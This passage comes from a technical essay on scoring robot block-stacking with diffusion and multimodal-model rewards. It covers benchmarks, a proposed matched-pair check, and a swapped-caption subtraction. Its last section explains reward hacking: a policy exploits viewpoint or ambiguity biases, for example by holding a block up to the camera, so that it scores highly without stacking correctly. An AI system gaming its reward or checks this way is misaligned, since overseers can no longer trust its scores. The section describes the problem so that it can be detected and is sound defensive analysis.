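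*ARM-FM* (2025) tried the same approach in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, with a negative description as the baseline, and it made no progress on any task. *ARM-FM* suggests weak spatial reasoning and the unusual look of the pictures as possible causes, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. *ReCLIP* (2022) gives more direct evidence on arrangement because it tested whether CLIP could match a sentence to the right one of two images, which is the comparison a reward depends on. CLIP did well when the images showed different objects, but its accuracy was close to 50 per cent when they differed in a spatial relation.

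*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 multimodal language models could judge whether a robot had completed its task, using 2,197 recorded attempts. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models may do better.

One part of FailBench is similar to the blocks case. It has 50 successes, 25 attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object, and 25 in which an object ended up in the wrong place or state. Gemini 3 Flash scored 79 per cent on this part, Gemma-4-31B scored 71 and GPT-4o scored 57. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models judge placement, because a judge that missed all 25 errors of place or state but got everything else right would score 75. Navasardyan and colleagues looked through some of the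 errors by hand and found that models mostly caught wrong objects and mostly missed objects released in the wrong place, but they stress that they did not count these cases.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model specifically to give rewards. It grades a video of a robot from 1 to 5 according to how far the task has progressed. To get examples of failure, they kept videos of successful attempts and changed the instructions, for instance by pairing a video of a pepper going into a pot with "place pepper in the shelf". This teaches the model to compare instructions for one video, which is closer to caption selection than to a reward's task. It still worked on a real robot:

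| Success in 20 trials, % | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 10 |
| Trained with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as reward | 10 | 45 |
| Trained with RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Trained with human judgements | 75 | 90 |

RoboReward 8B does worse on unfamiliar data. It averages 62 per cent on FailBench, while the general model that Lee and colleagues built it from averages 68 per cent. None of these tests compares a multimodal model with a diffusion score on the same swapped scenes, so they can't show which would make the better reward for the blocks.

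### Checking a prompt with matched pairs

In the 2025 follow-up to TADPoLe, Luo and colleagues computed the reward for one expert video and one poor video before training, then chose timestep and window settings that gave the expert video a higher reward. This check saves compute-intensive training runs, but the poor video can differ from the expert one in many ways. A matched pair of images that differ only in the arrangement would be a stricter test. The following procedure is a proposal based on the results for caption and image selection, and none of the diffusion-reward papers reports running it.

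1. Render a scene with the red block on top and then swap the two blocks, keeping the camera, light and background the same.
2. Write the right caption and the swapped caption in the same form.
3. Score both images with both captions, using the same noise samples for all four. Do this once with the number of samples planned for training and once with many more, to separate random error from lasting bias.
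4. Repeat with different block sizes, distances, viewpoints and backgrounds, and calculate the text, image and group scores.
5. Compare right stacks with wrong stacks from *different* settings too, since an agent isn't limited to matched scenes.

Suppose one pair, with the blocks at the far end of the table, gives these invented normalised scores:

| | "red on blue" | "blue on red" |
|---|---|---|
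| Red block on top | 6 | 3 |
| Blue block on top | 4 | 7 |

This pair counts towards the text, image and group scores. But if a stack with the blue block on top is close to the camera, it might score 20 for "red on blue", while a distant stack with the red block on top scores 6. A test limited to matched pairs would not detect that the wrong arrangement can score higher.

Each score should have a confidence interval. If 170 of 200 independent pairs pass the image test, the image score is 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 80 to 90. If all 200 pass, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 in a million comparisons. Two hundred small variations of one scene contain less information than 200 different scenes. In step 5, each image appears in many comparisons, so the interval should come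 from resampling whole scenes, not single comparisons.

Cropping the image around the blocks is also worth testing, because the blocks then fill more of the picture. In Navasardyan and colleagues' study, cropping raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points but lowered its accuracy on the part with wrong objects and placements by 4 points, a difference of only four attempts.

### Subtracting the swapped caption

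The close-up problem has a simple partial remedy. Write the matching score as

$$s(x,c) = a(x) + b(c) + m(x,c),$$

where $a(x)$ depends only on the image, $b(c)$ only on the caption, and $m(x,c)$ on how the two fit together. Let $c'$ be the swapped caption and use the difference as the reward:

$$R(x) = s(x,c) - s(x,c') = \big[b(c)-b(c')\big] + \big[m(x,c)-m(x,c')\big].$$

The image term $a(x)$ cancels, whatever it contains. The first bracket is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which image scores higher. With the denoising error, the reward becomes $D(x,c') - D(x,c)$. The unconditional error cancels, so the program no longer needs a pass with an empty caption, but it still needs two passes per noise sample, as TADPoLe does.

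The subtraction also removes any part of the fit that both captions share, which the normalised score leaves in. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with captions $c$ and $c'$, the difference $R(x_1) - R(x_2)$ is exactly twice the margin from the earlier condition for image selection, with no offset. A model that selects captions well will therefore also select images well, but the subtraction can't help a model that picks the wrong captions.

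| Invented normalised scores | "red on blue" | "blue on red" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block on top, far away | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Blue block on top, far away | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Blue block on top, close up | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| Blocks side by side | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Empty table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The normalised score gives the highest reward to the close-up of the wrong stack, and it rewards even two blocks side by side more than the correct stack. Using the difference instead gives the correct stack the highest reward.

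The subtraction doesn't remove effects that multiply the fit rather than add to the score. Blocks look larger near the camera, which widens the gap between the two captions' scores, so a correct stack will get a larger reward there than far away. An agent might then keep pushing a finished stack toward the camera. Dividing the difference by the squared distance between the two noise estimates would remove this effect in the idealised example, where every correct stack would get 1 and every wrong one −1. But with no blocks in view, the two estimates are almost identical, and dividing by a number near zero would turn tiny errors into large rewards. Capping the reward is simpler and probably safer.

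### More wrong arrangements, partial progress and wording

Two blocks can go wrong in more ways than one. They can stand side by side, lean against each other or fall off the table. With three blocks in a stack there are already five wrong orders. A program could subtract the highest score among several wrong captions $c_1, \dots, c_n$:

$$R(x) = s(x,c) - \max_j s(x,c_j)$$

The image term is the same in every score, so it still cancels. But each caption adds a pass through the network, and the list of captions covers only the mistakes someone thought of.

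The difference also gives little guidance at the start. In the invented table, an empty tabletop and two blocks side by side both get zero, although the second is closer to the goal. In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that agents learnt much faster from a model trained to grade progress than from one trained to detect only success or failure. One could give the arm a sequence of prompts, such as "a gripper holding a red block" followed by the finished stack, but each prompt would need its own check.

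Rewording a prompt can change the result even when the meaning stays the same. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) found that when CLIP provided the reward, different prompt templates produced agents of very different quality. The paper suggests describing the finished state instead of using an action verb such as "open", because CLIP was trained on captioned images.

Multimodal language models have the same weakness. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave models the same robot recording with several wordings of the same instruction. In one example, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" received opposite grades. When the rewording replaced an action with the state it should produce, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded 61 per cent of recordings as a failure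 under one wording and a success under another. The share was 16 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9 per cent for the smaller RoboReward model, which has 4 billion parameters. The RoboReward model may have had an advantage because the benchmark uses recordings from RoboReward's test collection.

A caption's wording causes problems when it raises some images' scores more than others. Raising every score equally does no harm, because a reward uses the same wording throughout. The matched pairs should therefore include several wordings of both captions. Researchers should then test the best wording on new scenes, because a wording chosen as the best of many scored well partly by luck.

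### When a policy searches for high scores

A fixed test set measures accuracy on scenes a researcher chose. A policy in training produces its own scenes and learns to repeat those with the highest rewards. If the score is too high for some unusual scene, training makes that scene more common. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) calls the general problem *reward hacking*, in which optimisation raises the score without a matching gain in the quality it should measure.

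An example with invented numbers shows why high average accuracy doesn't prevent this. Suppose right stacks have an average score of 3 and wrong stacks an average of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1 from scene to scene. A right stack then scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 98 per cent of the time. But among 1,000 different wrong stacks, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one scores above 3. So if an agent has built many wrong stacks and only one typical right one, its highest-scoring stack may be a wrong one.

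Random noise in the denoising error is less dangerous than lasting bias. If the program draws new noise each time, a score that is high by chance won't repeat when the agent returns to the same scene, although the noise slows learning. An error caused by the viewpoint or the size of an object will repeat, so the agent can learn to produce it. Suppose the arm holds the red block up to the camera while the blue block lies lower, on the table behind it. In the picture, red is above blue and both are large. The scores might be 21 for "red on blue" and 14 for "blue on red", a difference of 7, while the difference for the finished stack is only 3. Subtracting the swapped caption's score doesn't help, because the picture does look more like "red on blue" than "blue on red".

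This scene is hypothetical, but multimodal judges make similar mistakes with camera angles. In one FailBench recording, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views showed them still on the table. The model had all three views and still reported a success. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tend to judge ambiguous scenes as successes. That bias is worse than random mistakes in a reward, because an agent could learn to make its scenes ambiguous.

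Jeung and colleagues provide some evidence of what happens when an imperfect score is used for selection. They had models pick the best of several recorded attempts. Among models with similar average error, those whose grades changed more with the wording picked worse attempts, so average error alone did not predict how well a model would choose. But picking from a fixed set of recordings is a much weaker search than training a policy.

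Offline accuracy is still useful. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the policy's success. Most of these reward models were versions of one model at different stages of training, and the tasks had no swapped arrangement for a policy to exploit. The result is a good reason to reject a reward that fails an offline test, but it doesn't show that a reward that passes is safe.

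The reward is worth checking throughout training. In simulation, the positions of both blocks are available, so the program can compare the reward with the actual arrangement at every step. On a real robot, a person can regularly look at the highest-scoring images. If the reward keeps rising while the share of correct stacks stays flat or falls, training should stop. The misleading scenes can then be added to the test set for the next version of the reward. A second camera would expose the trick with the raised red block, provided the reward requires a high score from both views instead of averaging them.
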